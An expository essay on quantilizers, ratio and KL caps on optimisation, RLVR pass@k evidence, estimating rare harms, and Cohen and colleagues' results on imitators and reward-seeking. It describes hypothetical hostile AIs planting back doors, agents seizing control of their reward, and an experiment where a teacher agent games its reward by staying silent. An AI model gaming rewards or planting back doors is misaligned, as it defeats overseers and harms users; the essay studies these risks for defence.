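A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* treats Taylor's optimality theorem as the important part of the work on quantilizers. The theorem assumes that designers know only a limit on the average hidden cost under the base policy. If they can also rule out some of the possible costs, the guarantee either improves or stays the same.

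A similar trade-off appears in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), which starts from several models instead of one base policy. The user believes that at least s of the k models are safe but doesn't know which ones. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability each model gives it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. For every possible set of unsafe outputs, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

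Suppose there are three models and the user trusts two of them. One model gives a brilliant answer a probability of one half, and the other two give it one in a billion. The algorithm then returns that answer with probability one in a billion per round, because only the two lowest probabilities count. Kalai and colleagues consider this loss inherent because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. They prove that no rule can reduce the worst-case risk without abstaining more often. As an example of a harmful output that experts had accepted as useful, they cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency approved and that turned out to contain a back door planted by the National Security Agency.

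A risk limit can improve performance when there is data on the harm. Prinster and colleagues choose their ratio cap using the safe policy's recorded violations, weighting each by how much more likely the action is under the new policy. In one of their tasks, designing biological molecules, a violation was an infeasible design. A moderate risk limit improved performance because the optimiser wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs. An infeasible molecule has no use, so B and G didn't overlap, and avoiding B helped the optimiser find G. The same method would have almost no recorded violations to reweight if the harm were a back door that appears once in a billion programs.

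If a guarantee covers every possible harm of base probability b, the policy cannot reliably produce outputs with base probability below b/δ. This limit may not apply when the guarantee uses knowledge of the harm.

### The debate over power and danger

Writers on AI safety forums disagree about how much this matters. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* takes the pessimistic view that any power a quantilizer gains over the generative model it samples from comes with an equal increase in danger. A model that writes down what a good person would do will almost never describe how to take over the world, but it will almost never solve quantum chemistry either, because both are improbable under the base policy.

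The post describes two ways to get better performance from the model. The user can prompt it to imitate an extremely capable person, or draw many outputs and keep the best. Both make rare outputs more likely, and the post raises a concern about where those outputs come from. The best of many biology plans might come from the model imitating a brilliant biologist on the best day of their life, or from the model imitating a deceptive AI that is pretending to be one.

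This is a reason to expect B and G to be connected, and it means the worst case can occur. Suppose the base model solves a problem only when it plays either a benign genius, with probability 9.9 × 10⁻⁸, or a hostile AI that plants a back door in every solution, with probability 10⁻⁹. If no other character writes back doors, then g is 10⁻⁷, b is 10⁻⁹, and 1% of solutions contain a back door, which is the most the bound allows. If the back doors came instead from a clumsy criminal who never solves the problem, keeping only solutions would remove all of them.

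So the post's claim is right about worst cases. Wahi proves more generally that if one set of policies includes another, the proxy's largest possible overestimate is at least as large for the first set as for the second. A looser ratio cap permits every policy that a tighter one does, so loosening the cap can't reduce the worst possible harm. Whether actual harm rises with power depends on how many of the model's most capable characters are hostile, which the bounds don't measure.

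One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter expected the purely statistical trade-off to be fairly unimportant compared with the danger that the training distribution isn't safe. This is convincing for light filtering. A 0.01-quantilizer multiplies the risk by at most 100, while a developer who believes that b is 10⁻⁹ when it is really 10⁻⁵ has underestimated the risk by a factor of 10,000. But the statistical factor is larger than that for an output that needs a cap of ten million, so the commenter and the post are mostly talking about different amounts of optimisation.

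Another commenter noted that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit, and the post's author doubted that useful limits exist. Taylor's theorem needs no such limit, provided that the average hidden cost under the base policy is known. But the author's doubt also applies to that average, because one unforeseen catastrophe could account for nearly all of it.

A third commenter suggested improving the model gradually by repeatedly asking for fairly good biology research and training on the results, so that the model's idea of "fairly good" drifts upwards. The author wasn't reassured, since a continuous path could lead from a typical human to a very dangerous model. As far as guarantees go, the author is right, because the caps on risk multiply across rounds. If each round keeps the best tenth of the previous round's outputs, it can make a dangerous output up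 to ten times as likely. Five rounds reach the full limit of 100,000, and seven allow a factor of ten million. Small steps might still help if people can inspect the model between them, but that would be a separate safeguard.

The post also objects that selection with a cap of 100,000 takes 100,000 draws per output but provides only about 17 bits of optimisation. It therefore predicts that larger models trained for longer would be more competitive. In the forfeiture argument, a better base model raises g instead of C. This improves the exchange rate if the frequency of useful outputs rises by a larger factor than that of harmful ones. If a more capable base model also writes back doors more often by the same factor, b/g does not change.

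A ratio cap limits how much likelier a policy can make an output than the base policy does, so a cap of 100,000 leaves plenty of room for unlikely outputs. A blunter form of the pessimistic view is that a developer who wants an AI to cure cancer wants something unlikely, and so can't also restrict the AI to likely things. This objection is correct when the cure is rarer than the threshold and the developer assumes nothing about the harm.

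Cohen and colleagues expect only "decently-superhuman" performance from their proposal and write that they have "no roadmap to A+ performance". Under their scheme, the agent would also sometimes stop and ask people for help instead of acting.

They accept this because, in the settings that worry them, an agent can keep its reward close to the maximum indefinitely only by taking control of how people issue the reward. They therefore regard preventing near-maximal reward as a bare minimum for safety in many settings. On this view, much of the reward that a risk limit forfeits doesn't reflect performance anybody wanted. A developer would still lose any excellent outputs that are as rare as the exploits, and couldn't tell the two apart by reward alone.

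## How likely useful and harmful outputs are under a pretrained model

The performance lost to a risk limit depends on g and b, the base probabilities of the useful and the harmful event. Developers can often estimate g by sampling, because many useful outputs are common enough to count and a program can check them. The worst harms are too rare to estimate this way. Other methods can find rare harms and estimate their probability, but the only standard way to prove that b is small is to sample a great many outputs and find no harm. In the running example, where b is 10⁻⁹, that takes about three billion outputs.

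### From pass@k to a price in nats

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability g, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − g)^k.

If a base model has an even chance of solving a problem within 1,000 attempts, its chance g of solving it on a single attempt is about 0.0007. A policy that solves the problem every time must then have a KL divergence from the base model of at least ln(1/g), or about 7.3 nats.

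Published figures are usually averages over a whole benchmark, but finding g for a problem requires the results for that problem. A pass@256 of 50% could mean that the model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, or that it solves every problem about once in 370 attempts.

If every attempt fails, g may be zero or just small. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard bound for this case. After n failed attempts, g is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence.

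| Attempts, all failed | g is at most | KL needed to succeed every time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 | at least 1.2 nats |
| 256 | 0.012 | at least 4.5 nats |
| 8,192 | 0.00037 | at least 7.9 nats |
| 16,384 | 0.00018 | at least 8.6 nats |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | at least 11.5 nats |

In the running example, a developer can reliably get any output with g of at least 10⁻⁵. It takes about 300,000 failed attempts to show that g for a problem is below that threshold (last row).

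The checker can make g look too high or too low. Rao and colleagues found that many solutions that pass on hard problems contain bad reasoning, so counting passes overstates g. Formatting problems make g look too low. Wu and colleagues found that base models often wrote answers in a form the checker rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. Wu's team therefore clarified the prompts and made the checker more tolerant.

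The sampling settings also affect g and b. The main experiments use a temperature of 0.6 and drop the least likely tokens at each step, so they measure g under those settings. A developer who compares g with b needs to measure both under the same settings.

### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems the base model could already sometimes solve.

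A reason to expect the latter is that the GRPO algorithm scores each attempt against the average of its group, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) points out. If every attempt in the group fails, they all get the same score and the problem contributes nothing to the update. With g at 10⁻⁵ and groups of eight, it would take about 12,500 groups on average to get one success on a problem.

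Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models with their trained versions over many attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used pretrained Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In a separate run, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the rate of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

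Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model had solved 25 of these problems, and at least one solution was properly reasoned for 24 of them. This shows that the base model can solve such problems with valid reasoning, though g could still be well below the measured pass rate.

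Wu and colleagues made the same comparison with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per mathematics problem and 16,384 on some puzzles. One of their trained models, the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL, went through unusually long reinforcement learning designed to keep it exploring. Across 3,404 questions, its second version solved 48 that the base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model solved. Some of these changes are due to luck, since a model with a g = 10⁻⁴ chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 8,192 attempts 44% of the time. But luck alone wouldn't produce more than three times as many losses as gains.

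Results for the first version of ProRL on three kinds of puzzle show how different the outcomes can be:

| Puzzle | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Larger k | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard version | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

The base model reaches 90% on the 20-vertex puzzles at k = 4,096, although the second row looks like a new ability if one tests only a few attempts. If all the puzzles were equally hard, g would be about 1 in 1,800, and raising it to 88% would need a ratio cap of roughly 1,600, or at least 6.2 nats of KL. The puzzles probably vary in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide.

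In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a falling pass@k doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. A problem that the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of almost 1. Further training on that problem can't raise this figure, but it can still concentrate probability on a few solutions and lose rare solutions to other problems. In their run with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

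They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. With no correct solutions to reinforce, the algorithm could only make the sampled wrong ones less likely, which left more probability for other outputs.

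This is good evidence that training needn't shrink the set of solvable problems, but weaker evidence that it reaches very rare solutions. After 256 failures, g could still be as high as 1.2%. The method that Chen and colleagues finally recommend also gains only 0.4 points or less at k = 256 on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it gains 10 points, but that is only three of 30 problems.

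Training on another model's solutions seems to work better. Cai and colleagues gave models a few solutions written by a teacher model, for problems at or just beyond the limit of what they could solve in 256 attempts, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, this had raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues also found that training a model on a stronger model's reasoning improved its pass@k at every k. The bounds still apply in both cases, because they hold for the trained policy whatever it learned from.

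*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation between these two positions. It attributes new abilities to improvements in existing ones, because the chance of completing a chain of steps falls exponentially with its length. For example, a base model that gets each of 20 steps right 60% of the time completes the chain about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it would succeed 36% of the time. The model could already do each step, but the full solution is now about 10,000 times as likely. A test that gave the base model 256 attempts would have found a solution less than 1% of the time.

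*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR) changes the final distribution over outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found that standard RLVR training suppresses unlikely words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. The model could therefore lose rare solutions that depend on these words.

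Losing rare solutions matters in practice because, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes, repeated attempts help most on problems a model solves only occasionally. The paper recommends reporting how many problems the base model solves but the trained model does not, since a higher single-attempt score can hide these losses. Its evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

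### What the dispute implies for the risk limit

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable rather than producing new ones, a ratio cap should still allow most of its gains. The base model, given up to 16,384 attempts per question, also solved about 98% of the questions that the second version of ProRL solved. Most of these questions therefore probably have g above 10⁻⁵, so the running example's cap of 100,000 would allow a policy to solve them every time. For the other 48 questions, the base model's failures don't show whether g is above or below that threshold.

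This conclusion may not hold for superhuman outputs, for two reasons. First, ProRL's base model had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, so it didn't only imitate people. A pretrained model without that step might have a much lower g. Second, the benchmark problems have known answers, so a base model's success rate on them is weak evidence of its chance of writing a proof that no mathematician has found. A developer also couldn't distinguish a g of 10⁻¹² from one of 10⁻²⁰ by sampling.

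Measuring how far trained models diverge from their base models would help, because success rates give only a lower bound on the divergence. For example, the rise from 12% to 96% on hard graph colouring implies an average divergence of at least 1.9 nats per prompt. Yue and colleagues tried a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 and found similar single-attempt accuracy but a much lower pass@128 than training without it. They report perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to a text's tokens, but not the KL divergence. On two competition problems, the trained model's answers had about as low a perplexity under the base model as the more typical of the base model's own answers.

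One can calculate KL divergence from perplexities, but small differences in perplexity add up over a long answer. Suppose a trained model writes 2,000-token answers that have a perplexity of 1.20 under the trained model and 1.25 under the base model. The KL divergence is then 2,000 · ln(1.25/1.20), or about 82 nats.

A measured divergence would also give a lower limit on g. If a trained model solves a problem with probability a and diverges from the base by D nats on that prompt, the earlier bound rearranges to

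g ≥ e^(−(D + ln 2)/a).

With a = 0.9 and D = 10 nats, g is at least 7 × 10⁻⁶. With D = 82 nats, the lower bound falls to around 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to be informative. A large D doesn't show that g is small, because much of the divergence may come from changes in style unrelated to solving the problem.

### Raising g without selecting outputs

A developer can also raise g by changing how the base model runs. A clearer prompt, more tokens for reasoning or access to a calculator can all make a correct answer more likely, without anyone ranking outputs and keeping the best. The developer then treats the model with its new prompt or tools as the base policy and applies the ratio cap relative to that policy.

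*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) defines success as reaching a correct solution within a fixed number of tokens, and compares that number with the average number the base model needs. Suppose the number of tokens needed to reach a solution follows an exponential distribution with an average of 10,000. If the model can reason for 1,000 tokens, its probability of success, g, is 9.5%. Allowing 20,000 tokens raises g to 86% without changing the model's weights.

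This helps only if b doesn't rise by as much. A longer answer has more room for a harmful step, and a tool lets the model do things it could previously only describe, so the developer needs a new estimate of b for the new setup.

### Estimating harms too rare to observe

For b, the developer needs an upper limit. The simplest way to get one is to sample from the base model and find no harm. The same 3/n rule then applies:

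| Base-model outputs, none harmful | b is at most | Ratio cap for a risk limit of 10⁻⁴ | Smallest g fully available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 0.1 |
| 30 million | 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 100,000 | 0.00001 |

The last row takes 100,000 times as many outputs as the direct test of the optimised policy, which needs 30,000. The extra work could be worthwhile if one very large test of the base model covered many optimised policies, or if testing the optimised policy were dangerous. Otherwise the bound is mainly useful when the developer has another reason to believe that b is small.

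Importance sampling can estimate rare probabilities with far fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it by altering a model's internal activations to create a less safe version that produces harmful outputs more often. If πₛ is this altered model, then

b = the average, over outputs y from πₛ, of π₀(y)/πₛ(y) if y is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the altered model writes a back door 10% of the time, and the programs with back doors are on average 10⁻⁸ times as likely under the original model as under the altered one. The estimate of b is then 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁹, and 1,000 samples from the altered model would include about 100 back doors on which to base it.

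Importance sampling can underestimate harm because the altered model may not produce every kind of harmful output. If it writes crude back doors but almost never subtle ones, the samples will probably contain no subtle ones, and the estimate will be too low with no sign that anything is missing. The weights can also vary enormously between long outputs, and when they do, a few samples dominate the result. Importance sampling is therefore a good way to find harmful outputs, but it can't reliably show that there are none.

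The same technique could estimate g for a superhuman output that a trained model produces reliably. A developer could sample successful proofs from the trained model and weight each by the ratio of its probability under the base model to its probability under the trained model. If the samples missed some kinds of proof, the estimate of g would be too low, which is the safer error for a developer deciding whether a cap is loose enough.

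Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) prove lower bounds on b in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. Their method treats a model's possible answers as a tree that branches at each token. It explores the branches that seem most likely to turn harmful, based on the model's internal activations, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The search can miss harmful answers but never counts one twice, so the total can't exceed b.

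They tested models with prompts about explosives, hacking and bank robbery, using a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens. Where the search found harmful answers, it proved lower limits on b between about 10⁻³⁴ and 10⁻⁶. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, and its upper limits were never below 0.038. In one case, the two methods together established only that b was at least about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ and, with 95% confidence, below 0.038.

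Those upper limits are so high mainly because a budget of 1,000 tokens covers fewer than 100 short answers. More sampling would lower them, but the tree search can show only that b is too large. The highest lower limit, 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for a bank-robbery prompt, is over 1,000 times the running example's b. At a risk limit of 10⁻⁴, it would rule out any guarantee based on a cap above about 75.

The results also depended heavily on temperature. For one model and prompt, increasing the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 raised the proven lower limit from about 4 × 10⁻³⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In several tests, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. This check is crude, and detecting a subtle back door would require a much better one.

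All these methods can work one prompt at a time, but a product receives millions of different prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each prompt in a sample is to elicit a given behaviour, then uses the highest probabilities to forecast how likely the worst prompts in a much larger set are to elicit it. This can warn developers about a harm before it appears, but the forecast assumes that the pattern among the worst sampled prompts continues among rarer ones.

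The guarantee also depends on how harm is spread across prompts. Suppose the base model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a back door on one prompt in a million, and no chance on the rest. Then b averages 10⁻⁹, as in the running example. Under a cap of 100,000, the optimised policy can at worst write a back door every time it sees one of the dangerous prompts. Its average risk would then be 10⁻⁶, 100 times lower than the risk limit. But this low average doesn't protect against an attacker who finds one of those prompts and sends it repeatedly.

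A developer who estimates b at 10⁻⁹ usually argues that people almost never do the harmful thing, and assumes that the base model imitates people accurately enough that it almost never does it either.

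## Why high reward can be cheap when the base policy is an imitator

A base model can be less safe than the people it imitates. It can closely match everything they do and still assign some probability to things they would never do. Sampling from the imitator rarely produces these actions, but an optimiser searches for them. Cohen and colleagues prove that some policies with nearly the highest possible reward diverge very little from an idealised imitator, however well the people it imitates behaved.

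### Close to the imitator, infinitely far from the people

Suppose people choose between a harmless action and a harmful one, and never choose the harmful one. Call their policy τ. An imitator π₀ that has watched them gives the harmful action a probability of 0.001. Let the optimised policy π be the imitator itself, with no optimisation at all. Then:

- KL(π‖π₀) is 0, because the two policies are identical;
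- KL(τ‖π₀) is ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats, so the imitator is an excellent model of the people;
- KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because π sometimes does what people never do.

Making 0.001 smaller brings the second figure as close to zero as one likes, but the third figure stays infinite. Ordinary distances don't behave like this, since two towns that are each a mile from a third town can't be more than two miles apart.

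Training an imitator keeps KL(τ‖π₀) small by penalising low probability on what people did, but it barely penalises a little probability on what they didn't do. Suppose programmers write a back door once in a billion programs and the base model does so once in 100,000. This error adds about 10⁻⁵ nats per program to the training loss, which is too little for a developer to notice. But if the developer used the human rate for b, the base model's rate, and so chose a ratio cap of 100,000, the actual bound would be 100,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 1, which guarantees nothing.

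### Why a careful imitator can't rule out simple plans

More data would shrink many errors of this kind. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about errors that remain however much data there is.

Cohen and colleagues study a Bayesian imitator, which predicts a person's next action by taking a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts the next action from everything that has happened so far. When a person acts, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that action, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. In their version, called Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses cover every pattern that a program can compute, and each extra bit of program length halves the starting weight, which is a formal version of Occam's razor.

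Under one hypothesis, programmers always write honest code. Under another, they write honest code until somebody asks for a program in a brand-new language, and from then on they write whatever scores highest on the tests. Both hypotheses predict exactly the same behaviour until such a request arrives, so even a billion honest programs written before then can't distinguish them. The only reason to favour the first hypothesis is that the second takes a longer program to specify.

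The proof applies this trick to every hypothesis at once:

1. Choose an event E that has never happened and a policy with nearly the highest possible expected reward.
2. Give each hypothesis a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, and then predicts that people will follow the high-reward policy.
3. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
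4. Nothing that happens before E can change this ratio, so the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. Once E happens, the imitator gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it.

The largest ratio between the two policies is therefore at most 2^Δ, and the KL divergence is at most Δ · ln 2 nats. (The theorem as printed divides Δ by ln 2, which gives a figure about twice as large, but the proof supports the smaller one.)

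Δ is the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and a target level of reward, plus a constant for the code that searches for a policy. The policy's behaviour may be extremely complex, but its description is short because the program only has to specify the target and search for a policy that reaches it.

This table shows what different values of Δ imply. The last two columns give the share of the time that π could follow the high-reward policy after E, if the imitator gives that policy only the minimum probability.

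| Δ | Minimum probability left by the imitator | KL needed to follow the policy every time | Share allowed by a KL budget of 11.5 nats | Share allowed by a ratio cap of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 20.8 nats | 0.59 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 bits | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 69 nats | 0.17 | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 800 bits | 10⁻²⁴¹ | 555 nats | 0.02 | 10⁻²³⁶ |

The theorem is a much bigger problem for KL budgets than for ratio caps. If the reward-seeking policy takes 100 bits to describe, a budget of 11.5 nats still lets the agent pursue the reward without restraint about one time in six, while the ratio cap makes this extremely rare. In both cases, though, the imitator may give that policy far more probability than the theorem's minimum.

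The result is alarming because the divergence needed for high reward doesn't rise with the length of the task or the amount of training data. But the theorem doesn't show that a budget of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe. Even 800 bits is only 100 characters of code, and a working search procedure in an ordinary programming language would probably be longer.

More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof counts reaching a particular time step as an event, and some very late steps, such as step 10^(10^10), have very short descriptions.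 An agent may never reach those steps, so the result is less worrying in practice than it sounds. Their example of self-driving cars is more persuasive, since developers keep encountering road conditions that their enormous datasets don't contain.

The agent also doesn't have to cause the new event. It can imitate people until one occurs, which uses none of its KL budget, and then use the whole budget.

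This result assumes that the imitator reasons like Solomonoff induction, which nobody can compute exactly. It also assumes that the reward is simple to describe, as a running total is, and that the agent is clever enough to find the policies that maximise it. The result is a safety problem only if near-maximal reward is a bad sign, as Cohen and colleagues believe it often is. They defend the use of Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, which better machine learning might come to resemble. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

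Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. If an imitator gives a terrible plan a probability of 10⁻³⁰, sampling will in practice never produce it. The danger comes from an optimiser that raises this probability because the plan earns high reward.

### The silent teacher

To see whether real models leave similar openings, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in a conversation with a student. Mixtral, a language model used without further training, wrote the student's replies and was also the agent's base policy. A second model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The conversation ended at 256 tokens, so shorter turns allowed more rewards.

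The agent had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, and at each token it chose how much of the remaining budget to use. Cohen and colleagues did three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned much less than the others.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base policy, the agent learned to say nothing as the teacher. The student then said nothing either, and each empty exchange added 0.5 to the reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the 256 tokens. A limit of 10 nats was too low for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used nearly all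 of the 10 nats to fall silent and had moderate success.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the agent with the larger budget, where the base model has a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
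| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

More optimisation made the teacher both worse and simpler. Cohen and colleagues use a rough calculation to ask whether the imitator was at fault or whether people also occasionally behave like this. A policy within 10 nats of the base model can do something every time only if the base model does it at least once in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, attempts. They doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent is within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the human behaviour the imitator was trained on.

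The calculation is weaker than it looks because it applies to an agent that falls silent in every conversation, and the 10-nat agent didn't always do so. For an agent that falls silent in half its conversations, the threshold drops from one in 22,000 to about one in two billion, and it is hard to guess whether silent teachers are rarer than that. Text from the web may also include blank worksheets and broken transcripts with consecutive empty turns. Mixtral could then be imitating its data accurately, and the difference would be between the data and real teachers, which is just as bad for a developer who trusts teachers.

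The experiment supports part of the theory, because Mixtral assigned some probability to silence, a simple, unhelpful pattern, and the optimiser found and amplified it. But Cohen and colleagues point out that silence is simple in its own right, whereas the theorem is about policies that are simple because they maximise reward. The conversation also contained no new event for the agent to wait for, and Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator.

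A reader of Cohen and colleagues suggested applying the penalty at several scales, to a summary of the conversation as well as to the individual tokens. A summary depends only on the text, so by the data-processing inequality its divergence can't exceed that of the text under the same base model. The suggestion could therefore help only if the summaries had a separate base model that estimated more accurately than Mixtral how rarely teachers say nothing.

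### Quantilizers as optimisers with a few bits of output

An informal argument that doesn't use learning theory leads to a related conclusion, that a quantilizer with q = 2^(−n) performs about as well as a perfect optimiser that can output only n bits, give or take a constant number of bits. For a ratio cap of 100,000, n is about 17.

Suppose the best strategy that n bits can specify has probability at least 2^(−(n+c)) under the base policy, for some constant c. Then every strategy in the top 2^(−(n+c)) of the base policy's probability mass is at least as good, so a quantilizer with q = 2^(−(n+c)) always matches or beats that strategy.

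To show that the optimiser does at least as well, use a pseudorandom generator to produce a fixed list of samples from the base policy. About one in 2ⁿ of them belongs to the top 2^(−n), so one is almost certain to appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ samples. Its position in the list takes n bits plus a few more to write down, and the optimiser outputs that position. (This secures a strategy from the top fraction, but perhaps not one as good as the fraction's average, if a handful of strategies are far better than the rest.)

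People who make this argument count it against quantilizers, because safety researchers were already mostly dissatisfied with the idea of restricting an AI's output. How strongly this counts against them depends on what the bits can specify. The first half of the proof assumes that the base policy gives any n-bit strategy a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. This is plausible if the base policy acts at random. Roughly one in 2ⁿ random typists would start by entering a particular n-bit program into another computer and then switch themselves off, so they would take no further actions.

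A policy can probably earn high reward without diverging far from a base policy that imitates people. Suppose people steering a robot with a joystick succeed in making coffee half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer of their imitator then makes coffee every time. It is like an optimiser that chooses two bits of the imitator's random seed, so it can only select among things that people do. Choosing seventeen bits would select the best of about 100,000 human-like attempts, which is much less alarming than letting a superintelligent optimiser write any program.

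Cohen and colleagues' theorem partly restores the assumption. After a new event, a Bayesian imitator assigns a short reward-seeking program a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), even if no person would ever act that way. A 17-bit limit would probably still exclude such programs, because describing the event and the search likely takes more than 17 bits. A quantilizer with a q small enough to include them would no longer choose only among human-like actions.

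### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using a more pessimistic imitator as the base policy. The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the hypotheses it kept gives it.

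Suppose two hypotheses remain. One gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator takes A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.3. The other 30% of the time, it asks a person to choose.

This imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do, as long as the true description of the people is among the hypotheses it keeps. The ratio of π to the people is therefore never larger than the ratio of π to the imitator. Any policy within D nats of the imitator is also within D nats of the people, and any cap on the ratio to the imitator also holds for the ratio to the people. If people would never take an action, the imitator gives it probability zero, and any policy within either limit must do the same.

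This also makes the twins harmless. When the new event happens, a twin predicts reward-seeking behaviour and the true hypothesis predicts what people would do, so the pessimistic imitator detects the disagreement and asks for help. It rules out anything people might never do, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator rules out only what it knows they would never do.

The true hypothesis always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. Designers therefore want α well below w, but they have to guess w, and a smaller α means more questions. The guarantee also requires the true hypothesis to be one of those the imitator started with, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is unrealistic in many settings because a computer model of a person never matches the person exactly.

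They prove that the questions become less frequent. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. This permits infinitely many questions. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the sum would be finite, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

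In a toy experiment, an imitator recommended restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and a client would quit if the pattern of recommendations was clearly wrong. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 questions per run and no client quit. Only three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, and it asked a question on about 4% of those. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, the theorem's limit on the number of questions is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is almost no help in predicting how few to expect in practice.

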